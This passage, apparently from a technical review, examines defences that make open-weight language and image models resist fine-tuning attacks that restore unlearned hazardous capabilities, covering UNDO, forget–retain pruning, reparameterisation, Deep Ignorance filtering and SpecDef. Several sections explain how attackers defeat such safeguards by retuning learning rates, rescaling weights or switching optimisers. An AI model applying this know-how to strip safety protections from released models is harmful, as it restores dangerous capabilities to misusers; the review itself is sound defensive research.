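Distilling into random weights costs almost as much as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise. Their method, UNDO, first applies an ordinary unlearning method. It then damages the resulting weights θ_s by a chosen amount:

θ = (1 − α)θ_s + αβN,

where N is a set of random weights, α controls how much of the old model to replace, and β scales the noise. Finally, the damaged model learns to imitate the undamaged one. With α = 0 nothing changes, while α = 1 and β = 1 give completely random weights.

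Resistance rose with α, and so did the compute needed to repair the model. An α of 0.2 was enough for a noticeable benefit in the Korean experiment, but the arithmetic experiment required at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute. These attacks were more demanding than those on the image classifiers, because they trained directly on the capability for up to 500 steps and Lee and colleagues reported results for the learning rate that worked best for the attacker.

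The value of β mattered less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) also worked. In that case, the damage moves the weights by α times their total length, so α directly sets their distance from the original model, at least until repair begins. Lee and colleagues do not report how far the repaired models ended up from the originals.

They also tested UNDO on hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge in Google's Gemma-2-2B. With α = 0.25 and β = 0, it slowed relearning in every configuration they tested, but it also lowered scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and usefulness. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

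### Measured displacements in language models

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) provides some support in language models for the finding of Siddiqui and colleagues. Its method, REPO, trains a model not to produce toxic text. REPO changed the weights much more than NPO or DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another), and it resisted relearning much better. The comparison includes only three methods, so many other differences between them could explain the result.

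Chen and colleagues tested the claim more directly in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They used Llama models with about 1 billion and 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors. The task was then to make the models forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.

Extraction strength measures how much a model remembers. It is 1 minus the fraction of an answer that someone has to supply before the model can complete the rest. If a model needs the first 15 words of a 20-word answer, for example, its extraction strength is 0.25.

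The strongest attack was one pass of fine-tuning on the combined forget and retain sets, using a variant of Adam. In the table, recovery is the resulting rise in extraction strength, and all figures are averages over the three forget-set sizes. RMU pushes the model's activations on forget-set text in a random direction, and selective pruning removes neurons that are more active on the forget set than on the retain set. Forget–retain pruning is Chen and colleagues' own method, shown at the milder of two settings.

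| Method | Displacement, 1B | Recovery, 1B | Displacement, 3B | Recovery, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.9 | 0.315 | 1.4 | 0.376 |
| GradDiff | 0.6 | 0.318 | 0.9 | 0.358 |
| NPO | 0.7 | 0.205 | 1.5 | 0.198 |
| RMU | 0.8 | 0.637 | 1.5 | 0.700 |
| Selective pruning | 121 | 0.113 | 192 | 0.257 |
| Forget–retain pruning | 81 | 0.102 | 162 | 0.102 |
| Trained without the forgotten authors | 3.0 | 0.007 | 5.0 | 0.019 |

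The result in the 1B models broadly agrees with that of Siddiqui and colleagues. The two pruning methods moved the weights about a hundred times as far as the other methods and recovered the least. Both scored 0.49 for general usefulness before the attack, close to GradDiff and NPO, so the comparison is fairly even.

The pattern does not hold in the 3B models. Selective pruning moved the weights by 192 and recovered more than NPO, which moved them by 1.5. RMU moved the weights as far as NPO did but recovered over three times as much as NPO.

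The last row is the clearest counterexample. A model trained without the forgotten authors recovered almost nothing, although its distance from the original was only 3 to 5. A small distance is enough for resistance if the model's weights were never trained on the material.

Pruning moves a model far from the original because it sets weights to zero. At its usual setting, forget–retain pruning removes 3% of the weights in the 1B model's MLP layers, about 24 million of them, and moves the model by about 111. The removed weights were therefore typically about 0.02 in size. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, Adam would need roughly 2,000 steps to restore a weight of that size, many more than one pass through such a small dataset provides. This may be part of the reason pruned models resist short attacks. The knowledge that does return must come mainly through the remaining weights.

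### The alignment score and the pruning method

Chen and colleagues argue that which weights change matters more than how far they move. Their measure, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), compares the weights an unlearning method changes with those that matter most for the text to be forgotten and for the text to be retained.

For a weight Wᵢⱼ, let xⱼᶠ and xⱼʳ be the average strength of the activation that reaches it through input j on forget-set and retain-set text. The weight's importance for each set is

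Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × xⱼᶠ / xⱼʳ and Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × xⱼʳ / xⱼᶠ,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If D contains the squared change in every weight, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in exactly the same proportions.

Suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The input to the first is twice as active on forget-set text as on retain-set text, and the input to the second is half as active. Then F = (2, 0.5) and R = (0.5, 2). Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of about 0.73, changing only the second gives −0.73, and changing both equally gives zero. Making any of these changes a hundred times larger doesn't affect the score.

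The score can be expected to predict resistance to retain-only attacks because, in a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that reaches it. If an input is inactive on retain-set text, fine-tuning on that text cannot change the weights that multiply it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is weaker when the attacker also has the forget set, because forget-set text activates the input again.

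Forget–retain pruning applies the same idea. Within each row of a weight matrix, it ranks the weights by F, R and absolute size, and gives each one the score

S = rank(F) − β × rank(R) + λ × rank(|W|).

It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. A larger β better protects weights that matter for the retain set, and λ favours large weights so that the removal has a noticeable effect.

### How well each measure predicted recovery

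Chen and colleagues compared the two measures using Spearman's rank correlation. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with higher scores always recovered less, and 0 would mean no relationship. They used 30 models, covering three forget-set sizes, two model sizes and five methods, which did not include gradient ascent.

| Models compared | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −0.56 | −0.92 |
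| 3B | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| All except forget–retain pruning (24) | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The last row excludes the method built on the same idea as FRAG, because FRAG might favour that method. FRAG's correlation barely changes, while the correlation for distance almost disappears and becomes slightly positive (+0.13) among the 3B models.

The sample is small, though. If the 30 models were independent, the usual 95% interval would run from about −0.64 to 0 for distance and from −0.89 to −0.58 for FRAG. But the models are related, because each method appears six times.

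Pooling models with different forget-set sizes also makes distance look like a worse predictor of resistance. When GradDiff had to remove more authors from the 1B model, distance rose from 0.3 to 0.8 and recovery rose from 0.17 to 0.43, because there was more to change and more to restore. Among models that forgot the same number of authors, the correlation between distance and recovery was −0.6 to −0.9 for the 1B models and −0.2 to −0.6 for the 3B models. Each of these correlations is based on only five data points, so they show only that the pooled figure may understate the relationship.

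The paper's appendix lists displacement, FRAG and recovery for each 1B model, and these results reproduce the reported correlations for distance exactly, but not those for FRAG. After allowing for rounding, the printed FRAG scores give a correlation between −0.6 and −0.7, instead of −0.92. Without forget–retain pruning, they give between −0.2 and −0.4, about the same as distance, instead of −0.85. The correlations are weaker mainly because RMU's models recovered the most but scored slightly higher than NPO's. Chen and colleagues may have calculated the reported correlations from a different set of scores.

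They concede that FRAG hardly separates dense methods, which change nearly all the weights. In the paper's tables, which multiply scores by 100, GradDiff, NPO and RMU have average scores between 0 and 0.004 on the 1B model, compared with 0.39 for selective pruning and about 3 for forget–retain pruning. FRAG can therefore identify a targeted edit, but it poorly predicts which ordinary unlearning method will last.

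Chen and colleagues tested linear mode connectivity but found no barrier in 42 models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or forget–retain pruning, so the test could not rank them. Only selective pruning produced barriers.

### Models that are far away because they are broken

A damaged model can appear resistant because it can hardly answer anything, including the questions whose answers it was meant to forget. When Chen and colleagues removed the largest 3% of MLP weights from the 1B model, the displacement was 236, twice that of their own method. Extraction strength stayed low after the attack, at 0.033, but the model's usefulness score had fallen to zero and recovered to only 0.013. The researchers left such models out of the correlations, so collapse does not explain the weak result for distance.

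In another control, which left the model working, they added random noise to every MLP weight of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. This moved the weights a distance of 404 but lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity only from 58.3% to 56.2%. The model had forgotten very little and had almost nothing to relearn, so its accuracy of 53.5% after fine-tuning on the retain set only appeared to show resistance. Forget–retain pruning moved the same model by 443 and reduced accuracy to 42.9%, although MMLU also fell, from 78.8% to 66.8%.

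These controls show that displacement alone is a bad score for comparing arbitrary models. They don't test the methods of Siddiqui and colleagues, who repaired the model after adding noise and checked that it had forgotten the photographs. Chen and colleagues did not apply Weight Distortion or Weight Dist Reg to a language model. UNDO, which damages a model and then repairs it, comes closer to such a test, and it slowed relearning.

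### Prediction and cause

A defender needs distance to cause resistance, and a correlation cannot establish that. Adding noise, shrinking weights and pruning all move the model and destroy information stored in it, and either effect could explain the slower recovery. The noisy Qwen model kept most of its knowledge at a displacement of 404, which suggests that moving a long way is not enough. The model trained without the forgotten authors suggests that a long move is not necessary either.

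Chen and colleagues also compared pruned models that had moved almost equally far. At a displacement of about 120, recovery was 0.144 with selective pruning and 0.049 with their own method. This is further evidence that the choice of weights matters, although their method left the model less useful, with a score of 0.37 compared with 0.50.

Lee and colleagues' comparison of two student models comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the students had nearly the same outputs but different starting weights. It shows that information left in the weights speeds up relearning, but not that distance would slow relearning if the information remained.

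Even the more resistant methods only delayed a persistent attacker. When Chen and colleagues extended the attack on the 1B model from one pass to ten, extraction strength rose from 0.12 to 0.75 for forget–retain pruning and from 0.14 to 0.82 for NPO.

### Single examples and whole capabilities

Siddiqui and colleagues studied individual photographs because the task has a clear standard of success, but this choice makes their results hard to apply to fine-tuning attacks. An atypical photograph of an aeroplane provides little information about another, so an attacker who has only the retain set must rely on whatever remains in the weights. When the forget set contained atypical images from every class, training the retrained model on 100 of them did not help it classify the others.

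A harmful capability is easier to rebuild, because what a model learns from examples of it carries over to new requests. Someone who wants a model to write malware can collect examples and train on them, and so needs much less from the original weights. Destroying the information in those weights may still slow the attack, as it did for Korean and arithmetic, but the model can relearn the capability from the attacker's data.

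For this reason, matching a model that never saw the forgotten material is a weaker guarantee for capabilities than for photographs. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues showed this by quickly retraining the language model with filtered pre-training data.

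## Changing the weights without changing the model

Distance from the original model's weights predicted resistance to fine-tuning attacks in some experiments, but it cannot guarantee resistance. A defender can move the weights a long way without changing the model's outputs or the number of steps an attacker needs. A weight change that leaves every output unchanged is called a reparameterisation. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known kinds, which depend on the network's architecture.

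### Reordering the hidden units

A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function and passes on the result with another weight. A common choice for the function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. A network with one input x, two hidden units and one output computes

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ ReLU(w₂x).

Let the weights (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂) be (2, −1, 1, 5). The output is 2 for an input of 1, and 5 for an input of −1. If the defender swaps the two units, the weights become (−1, 2, 5, 1). The network now adds the same two terms in the opposite order, so it gives the same output as before for every input. Yet the distance between the old and new weights is √(3² + 3² + 4² + 4²) ≈ 7.1.

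Suppose the harmful task is to output 3 for an input of 1, and the attacker needs to get within 0.1 of that. The nearest weights to the original model that do this are about (2.19, −1, 1.32, 5), at a distance of 0.38. This harmful model has a swapped copy too, (−1, 2.19, 5, 1.32), which is 0.38 from the swapped model. A defender who checked only the first solution would find it 7.0 away from the swapped model and wrongly think the swap had worked.

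With the loss ½(f(1) − 3)² and a learning rate of 0.02, the attacker also needs 19 training steps whether the active unit comes first or second. In both cases, the first step changes that unit's weights from 2 and 1 to 2.02 and 1.04.

The same argument works for any network. Let P be the matrix that reorders the weights. Reordering two models in the same way preserves the distance between them, and it reorders the gradient in the same way as the weights. If one attack starts at θ₀ and another at Pθ₀, then

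Pθₜ − η∇ℓ(Pθₜ) = P(θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ)) = Pθₜ₊₁,

so the second attack remains an exact reordering of the first at every step. This is also true of Adam, which applies the same rule to every weight, as long as both attacks use the data in the same order.

Real networks have an enormous number of these copies. A layer with ten hidden units has 3.6 million possible orders, and each hidden layer can be reordered separately. Chijiwa writes out the reordering for a network of any depth. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the attention heads can also be reordered.

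The displacements can be very large. If a set of weights averages close to zero, a random shuffle moves it by about √2 times its total length, because the shuffled list is almost perpendicular to the original. In the 1B Llama model that Chen and colleagues tested, setting the largest 3% of the MLP weights to zero moved the model by 236, so the total length of the MLP weights is at least 236. Shuffling the MLP units would therefore move the model by roughly 330 or more. That is nearly three times as far as selective pruning moved it, but the shuffle would not affect recovery time.

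Reordering units can also produce a barrier. Halfway between the original two-unit network and its swapped copy, the weights are (0.5, 0.5, 3, 3). The network with these weights outputs 3 for an input of 1 and 0 for an input of −1, while the original and the swapped copy both output 2 and 5 for those inputs. A barrier between a model and its original is therefore not proof that the two differ in more than the order of their units.

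These examples do not explain away the results of Siddiqui and colleagues, because neither gradual training nor random noise is likely to produce an exact reordering.

### Scaling one layer up and the next down

For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so a defender can multiply the weights going into a hidden unit by α and divide those coming out by α without changing the model's outputs. If the unit has a bias, a constant added to its weighted input, the bias must be multiplied by α too, as in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) traces both reordering and rescaling to the same property of ReLU, which is that applying either change before the function gives the same result as applying it after.

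Unlike reordering, rescaling changes how the model trains. Let A be the diagonal matrix that multiplies the first layer's weights by α and the second layer's by 1/α. Since ℓ(Aθ) = ℓ(θ) for all weights θ, differentiating both sides gives

∇ℓ(Aθ) = A⁻¹∇ℓ(θ).

If an attack starts from the rescaled weights Aθ₀, its weights after t steps can be written as Aθₜ, and gradient descent gives

Aθₜ₊₁ = Aθₜ − ηA⁻¹∇ℓ(θₜ).

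Multiplying by A⁻¹ translates this back to the original scale:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηA⁻²∇ℓ(θₜ).

Attacking the rescaled model is therefore the same as attacking the original with a learning rate of η/α² for the first layer and ηα² for the second. A matrix that rescales the gradient in this way, like A⁻², is called a preconditioner. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) derives the general form for any invertible linear change that preserves the loss. For a reordering, the preconditioner is the identity matrix, which is why swapping the units had no effect on the number of steps. With Adam, the two learning rates become about η/α and ηα, because the size of the gradient hardly affects the size of Adam's steps.

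In the two-unit network, rescaling the active unit with α = 2 changes its weights from 2 and 1 to 4 and 0.5. The table shows how many steps the attacker then needs.

| Weights of the active unit | Distance to the harmful optimum | Steps at a learning rate of 0.02 | Steps at a learning rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.38 | 19 | 3 |
| 4 and 0.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 6 |

The rescaling moves the model by 2.1 but brings it closer to the harmful optimum. The attack becomes about three times as fast at the lower learning rate but half as fast at the higher one, because the steps now overshoot. An attacker who tuned the learning rate could finish in one step from either version, with a rate of about 0.2 for the original and 0.06 for the rescaled model.

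Tuning works so well here because the attacker has only one example to fit. In a larger network, rescaling raises the effective learning rate of one layer and lowers that of another, so changing a single learning rate generally cannot undo it. But the attacker can also rescale the weights before training. Defenders can use output-preserving changes too, as Rosati, Zeng and colleagues do in SpecDef, which raises curvature.

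A defender might try to correct for these effects by undoing any reordering and rescaling before measuring displacement. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which removing both made trained networks more linearly connected, so the correction can be informative. However, it doesn't cover every reparameterisation. For example, a ReLU unit with an incoming weight of zero outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, but neither reordering nor rescaling turns one version into the other. Attention layers also allow much larger families of output-preserving changes than ReLU layers do.

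### Stretching every coordinate

Distance also depends on the scale at which a model stores its weights. A defender can store cθ instead of θ, for some constant c, and have the model's code divide every weight by c before using it. The outputs stay the same, but with c = 10 every distance becomes ten times as large, including the distance to the harmful optimum.

The loss also becomes flatter. Each derivative with respect to the stored weights brings in a factor of 1/c, so the gradient falls by a factor of c and the curvature by c². For the distance D and the smoothness constant L, this means

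LD² → (L/c²)(cD)² = LD².

Nesterov's bound of about √(2LD²/ε) steps therefore stays the same. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L also takes exactly as many steps as before, because its learning rate is multiplied by c² while the gradient is divided by c. Each step is then c times as long and covers the same fraction of the distance.

For example, if the loss is ½θ² and the starting point is 100, stretching θ by a factor of 10 moves the start to 1,000 and lowers the curvature from 1 to 0.01, so LD² stays at 10,000. Nesterov's bound for reaching a loss of 0.005 is still about 2,000 steps, and gradient descent still needs only one.

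The bound for gradient descent on non-convex losses, (LD)²/ε², is unchanged once its tolerance ε is adjusted to match the new gradients. The numerator falls by a factor of c², but ε is a gradient size, and the same model now has a gradient c times smaller, so ε² falls by the same factor. The minimum number of Adam steps, found by dividing the distance by the longest possible step, grows by a factor of c at a given learning rate, but the attacker can offset this by multiplying the learning rate by c.

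Some networks' weights can be rescaled without any change to the code. Batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers, adjusts each unit's input to have a fixed spread, so multiplying the weights that feed into it by a positive constant does not change the result, as Zhao and colleagues note. ResNets normally use batch normalisation, so some of the displacement that Siddiqui and colleagues measured after weight decay may not have affected the model's outputs.

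Rosati, Carbo and colleagues took a language model with 160 million weights, kept it fixed, and trained one small added matrix to help sort news articles into four topics. The matrix started at zero, and the researchers multiplied its input by a scale s. Reducing s from 1 to 0.02 puts every solution 50 times farther from the starting point and makes the loss 2,500 times flatter.

The added distance gives no protection against an attacker who adjusts the learning rate. At a fixed learning rate, the median number of steps needed to reach 70% accuracy rose from 1 to 306, and with s at 0.015 or below, no run reached it within 500 steps. But multiplying the learning rate by 1/s² reproduces the original training run exactly, apart from rounding.

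We can therefore relate a distance between weights to training time only if we also know the curvature and have chosen coordinates. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general principle that if a quantity changes under an output-preserving transformation, it is a property of the particular weights, not of the function they compute. Even LD² has this problem, because it can change when different layers are rescaled by different amounts, though not when all the weights are scaled by the same factor.

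### The Deep Ignorance models

Recovery time also depends on how the weights represent the model, which makes comparisons between real models harder to interpret. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch to test whether removing hazardous biology from the training data makes a model harder to attack. Their strong filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the main pre-training data. The model trained with this filter is the one that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues later retrained so quickly.

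O'Brien and colleagues had reported much greater resistance. Their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on biology papers. This was more than ten times as much as the defences they tested from other researchers, which are added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid Circuit Breaking. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt, and none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts.

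Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested whether the filtered model's slower recovery depended on the particular weights used to represent the model. They compared it with a model trained on unfiltered data, using each model as published and after a rescaling that changed its weights but not its outputs. The attack was one pass of fine-tuning on 1,173 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-bio, with 100 other questions held out for testing. The table gives average accuracy at the end of the attack and the median number of updates before training accuracy first reached 60%.

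| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the published unfiltered model in training accuracy and recovery time. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model recover more slowly than the published filtered one, although it removed no knowledge. Displacement would have been a poor predictor of recovery time here, since both rescalings moved the weights but one sped up recovery and the other slowed it.

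The researchers use these results to argue against guarantees based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Output-preserving changes alter the speed of training but leave two such measures the same: the information the weights hold about the harmful data, and the information the internal activations hold about the correct answers. A defender therefore can't conclude that a model is safe because either measure is zero. Any minimum recovery time based only on such a measure must hold for the version that trains fastest among those the attacker can reach.

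In one example, that minimum is a single step. A model has to output its input x, which is either 1 or −1. It computes ax and starts with a = 0, so its output is always zero and reveals nothing about the correct answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1, which solves the task.

The researchers conclude that a guarantee has to limit what happens during the attack, because the information in the released model is not enough. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is an artefact of the chosen parameterisation. Later they restrict the finding to their own runs and training budget, and accept that filtering can still be useful.

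The evidence supports the narrower conclusion. The experiment used one benchmark, three random seeds, and 293 updates of plain gradient descent at one learning rate. The researchers recorded accuracy only every 25 updates, so the original difference between 125 and 150 updates is a single measuring interval. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored six percentage points below the published unfiltered model.

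The comparison is also incomplete, because the researchers tested only a rescaling that slowed the unfiltered model down. If an attacker can speed up the filtered model by rescaling it, the same may be true of the unfiltered model. Filtering might still give an advantage when both models are at their fastest.

The training data matters too. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers in their attack, whereas this attack used questions of the same kind as the test. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-bio, and they removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. Some of the recovery in the later experiment may therefore come from learning to take the test rather than from learning biology.

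Rescaling had a larger effect on a very small version of BERT. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues first made it unlearn the difference between two news topics, then measured how long it took to relearn. Rescaling the weights without changing the model's outputs cut this from 280 steps to 25, even though they chose the best of three learning rates for each version. This was a single run, and both versions did best at the highest rate tested, so higher rates might have narrowed the gap.

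### Moving the weights to protect privacy

Changing the weights while preserving predictions can still help against other threats. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses it to protect the privacy of people whose data a model has unlearned. The attacker has the model from before and after unlearning, and wants to find out whether a particular record was in the forget set or to reconstruct the record.

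Unlearning usually makes only small changes to the weights. With gradient ascent, the difference between the original and unlearned models is close to the gradient on the forgotten data, and an attacker can use that gradient to reconstruct an image. WARP makes further changes to the weights during unlearning that reduce the gradients on the forgotten data and move the weights further from the original model, while keeping predictions on the retained data nearly the same.

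Maheri and colleagues added WARP to six unlearning methods for image classifiers. They report that it reduced the attacker's advantage over guessing by up to 64% when the attacker could see only the model's outputs, and by up to 92% when the attacker also had the weights. However, the scores behind the 92% figure are 0.659 without WARP and 0.533 with it, where 0.5 means guessing, which works out to a reduction of about 79%. Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point in the worst case.

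Displacement helps here because the attacker learns about the forgotten data by comparing two sets of weights, and the extra movement makes the comparison less informative. A fine-tuning attacker doesn't need the original model because they can train directly from the released weights. Maheri and colleagues did not test WARP against relearning, but they suggest future research on whether similar changes could make unlearning harder to reverse. The smaller gradients might slow relearning at a fixed learning rate, but an attacker could at least partly compensate by raising that rate.

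## Raising curvature instead of distance

Some output-preserving changes raise curvature, which limits how large a step the attacker can take. Those that only add distance don't help the defender. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues saw no practical way to move a pre-trained model far from every harmful optimum, but they could make its curvature as high as they liked. Their method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), aims to force the learning rate so low that training barely changes the weights.

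The effect appears even in a model that only multiplies its input by one weight, w = 1. The harmful task is to output 2 for an input of 1, so the loss is ½(w − 2)², with a curvature of 1. Before release, the defender changes w to 1,000 and adds a second weight, c = 0.001, which multiplies the result. The output cw is still 1, but a change in c now changes the output by 1,000 times as much, so the curvature in that direction is 1,000², or a million. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker's first step moves c from 0.001 to about 100, and the output jumps to about 100,000.

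A learning rate of one millionth avoids this and solves the task in a single step. The nearest solution is now only 0.001 away, compared with 1 before, even though w has moved by 999, and this shorter distance cancels the effect of the higher curvature.

The delay comes from the model's other weights. Suppose the harmful task also requires a weight v, with an ordinary curvature of 1, to move from 0 to within 0.1 of 1. This takes 22 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but about 2.3 million at a learning rate of one millionth. In this example, the defence works by making one part of the model far more sensitive than the rest, even though it shortens the distance to a solution.

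### How SpecDef works

SpecDef applies the same idea to whole weight matrices. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Any weight matrix θ can be written as

θ = UΣVᵀ,

where V holds the input directions, U the output directions and Σ the singular values.

The defender first selects a few weight matrices and works out their singular values. In each matrix, the defender multiplies the largest ones by a number α, which gives a new list, Σ̃. A new layer placed directly after the matrix then shrinks the same directions by the same factor:

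θ = (UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ)(UΣ̃Vᵀ).

The right-hand bracket is the enlarged matrix and the left-hand bracket is the compensating layer. Their product is the original matrix, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors.

In most of their language-model experiments, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues enlarged 25 singular values in each of five randomly selected layers. Treating ten layers of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took less than 15 seconds. The method adds layers, which makes the model larger, and treating every layer roughly doubles the model's size.

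The required multiplier depends on the lowest learning rate at which the attacker can still make progress. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about 10⁻⁶, so the researchers suggest starting with a multiplier of about a million, though smaller ones were often enough.

Adam is also vulnerable, even though its steps don't grow with the gradient. In the small model, a step of 10⁻⁵ in c changes the output by 0.01 when the multiplier is 1,000, but by 10 when it is 1,000,000.

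### The bound on curvature

The theory behind SpecDef links the curvature of a layered network to the singular values of its weights. Some blocks of the network's Hessian are products of three matrices, A, B and C, where B is one of the weight matrices. The largest singular value of the whole Hessian H is at least as large as that of any block, which gives

σ₁(H) ≥ σᵣ(A) × σ₁(B) × σₛ(C) × cos φ₁ × cos φ₂.

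Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of a matrix, and σᵣ and σₛ are the r-th and s-th largest, with r and s chosen to give the highest bound. A and C depend on the data and the rest of the network. The cosines measure how well the directions that each matrix stretches line up with those of the next. If the other factors stay the same, multiplying σ₁(B) by 1,000 also multiplies the guaranteed curvature by 1,000.

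If the directions are perpendicular, a cosine is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Enlarging several singular values in several layers makes this less likely to matter. In single-layer tests, enlarging them in the value and output matrices of the attention layers worked well at every depth. Query and key matrices, which have many singular values near zero, were less effective.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues checked the bound using a three-layer network with four units per layer. When they raised σ₁(B) from 1 to 5,000, the average bound rose from 0.3 to about 1,470, and the actual largest singular value of the Hessian rose from 1.5 to about 3,520.

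Their proof that SpecDef raises this bound has a gap. It uses a block that contains both the enlarged matrix and the compensating layer. These multiply back to the original matrix, so the block does not grow. The conclusion can still hold because other blocks, including the one they measured in this check, contain the enlarged matrix without the compensating layer.

The bound also applies to the curvature of the network's output rather than that of the loss. The researchers argue that it carries over to the loss while the model is still bad at the attacker's task, but they concede that another source of curvature can dominate once the model has nearly learned the task.

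### What happened in the experiments

To test SpecDef, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues applied it to the Llama model that had unlearned hazardous biology with ELM, and then tried to restore the knowledge. They stopped each run when accuracy on WMDP-bio passed 60% or when training diverged. They counted a run as diverged if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, doubled. The table gives the average accuracy when training stopped and how many of the three runs had diverged.

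| Multiplier | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.62, none | 0.66, none | 0.65, none |
| 1,000 | 0.42, some | 0.24, all | 0.22, all |
| 2,500 | 0.31, all | 0.22, all | 0.17, all |
| 10,000 | 0.20, all | 0.22, all | 0.19, all |
| 1,000,000 | 0.22, all | 0.20, all | 0.18, all |

Every run with a multiplier of 2,500 or more diverged at all five learning rates tested, usually within 10 to 20 steps. The researchers count this as a success because an attacker has no use for a broken model.

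Preventing harmful question answering took a larger multiplier. A multiplier of one million was the only one that made every run diverge at every learning rate. A multiplier of 1,000 could help the attacker. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the runs stopped after 33 steps on average instead of 293, and at least one became harmful without diverging. Higher curvature makes the model respond more strongly to each step, which speeds up training as long as the steps are not too large.

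The pattern was similar in other models. When the attack on GPT-OSS-20b used LoRA, the undefended model took between 193 and 580 steps to become harmful, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run had diverged by step 10. In Stable Diffusion, applying the same multiplier to all the cross-attention layers left no detectable nudity in images generated after an attack, compared with an average of 311 detections without SpecDef. A multiplier of 100 on five layers gave an average of 420 detections, though results varied widely between runs.

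Before an attack, the defence changed scores on MMLU and three other general benchmarks by no more than one percentage point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also tried three optimisers that adjust their steps to the geometry of the loss or the weights. Sophia failed even with a multiplier of 1,000, and AdaHessian diverged in every run at 10,000. Muon did best. At its highest learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 cut its average recovery time from 316 steps to 140, but at 100,000 all its runs diverged.

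Starting from a higher loss on harmful data made little difference. SpecDef worked about as well on a Llama model without unlearning as on the ELM model, although unlearning with GradDiff first allowed a somewhat smaller multiplier. This comparison concerns starting loss, so it does not test weight-space distance.

The language-model results are somewhat uncertain because the lowest learning rate tested was 10⁻⁶, and SpecDef can make lower rates effective for an attacker. When the researchers tried to restore Van Gogh's style to Stable Diffusion, a multiplier of 10,000 protected the model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ but gave almost no protection at 10⁻⁷. A multiplier of a million restored the protection. The language-model runs also stopped when perplexity first doubled, so some of the models might have recovered with more training.

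### How far the limit extends

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove that an informed attacker can restore fast training with overhead that grows linearly with model size. They claim that this limit applies to any defence of released weights that works by slowing the convergence of harmful training.

The claim assumes that curvature is the only workable way to slow gradient descent. But the reasons given for rejecting bad local minima and distance are practical obstacles and previous experiments, which don't prove that defences based on either cannot exist.

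The remaining step is a theorem that only the weight matrices can supply unlimited curvature. It assumes that inputs are bounded and that the activation functions and their derivatives do not greatly amplify changes. Attention and normalisation layers need further conditions. These assumptions are reasonable for common architectures, but the theorem covers only defences that can raise curvature without limit while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged, so it does not apply to a defender who needs only a finite delay or who changes what the model computes on harmful text.

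Most of the earlier defences they tested are outside it too. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues examined the weight matrices of models treated with methods such as RepNoise, GradDiff and TAR, and found singular values much like those of the original model. Curvature-aware optimisers often undid these defences faster than Adam, but failed against SpecDef at high multipliers. The researchers suspect that the earlier methods make the harmful loss flat in certain directions. In an appendix, they concede that their framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class".

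The limit therefore covers defences that resemble SpecDef, and doesn't prove that every attempt to slow harmful training must fail.

### Accidents and determined attackers

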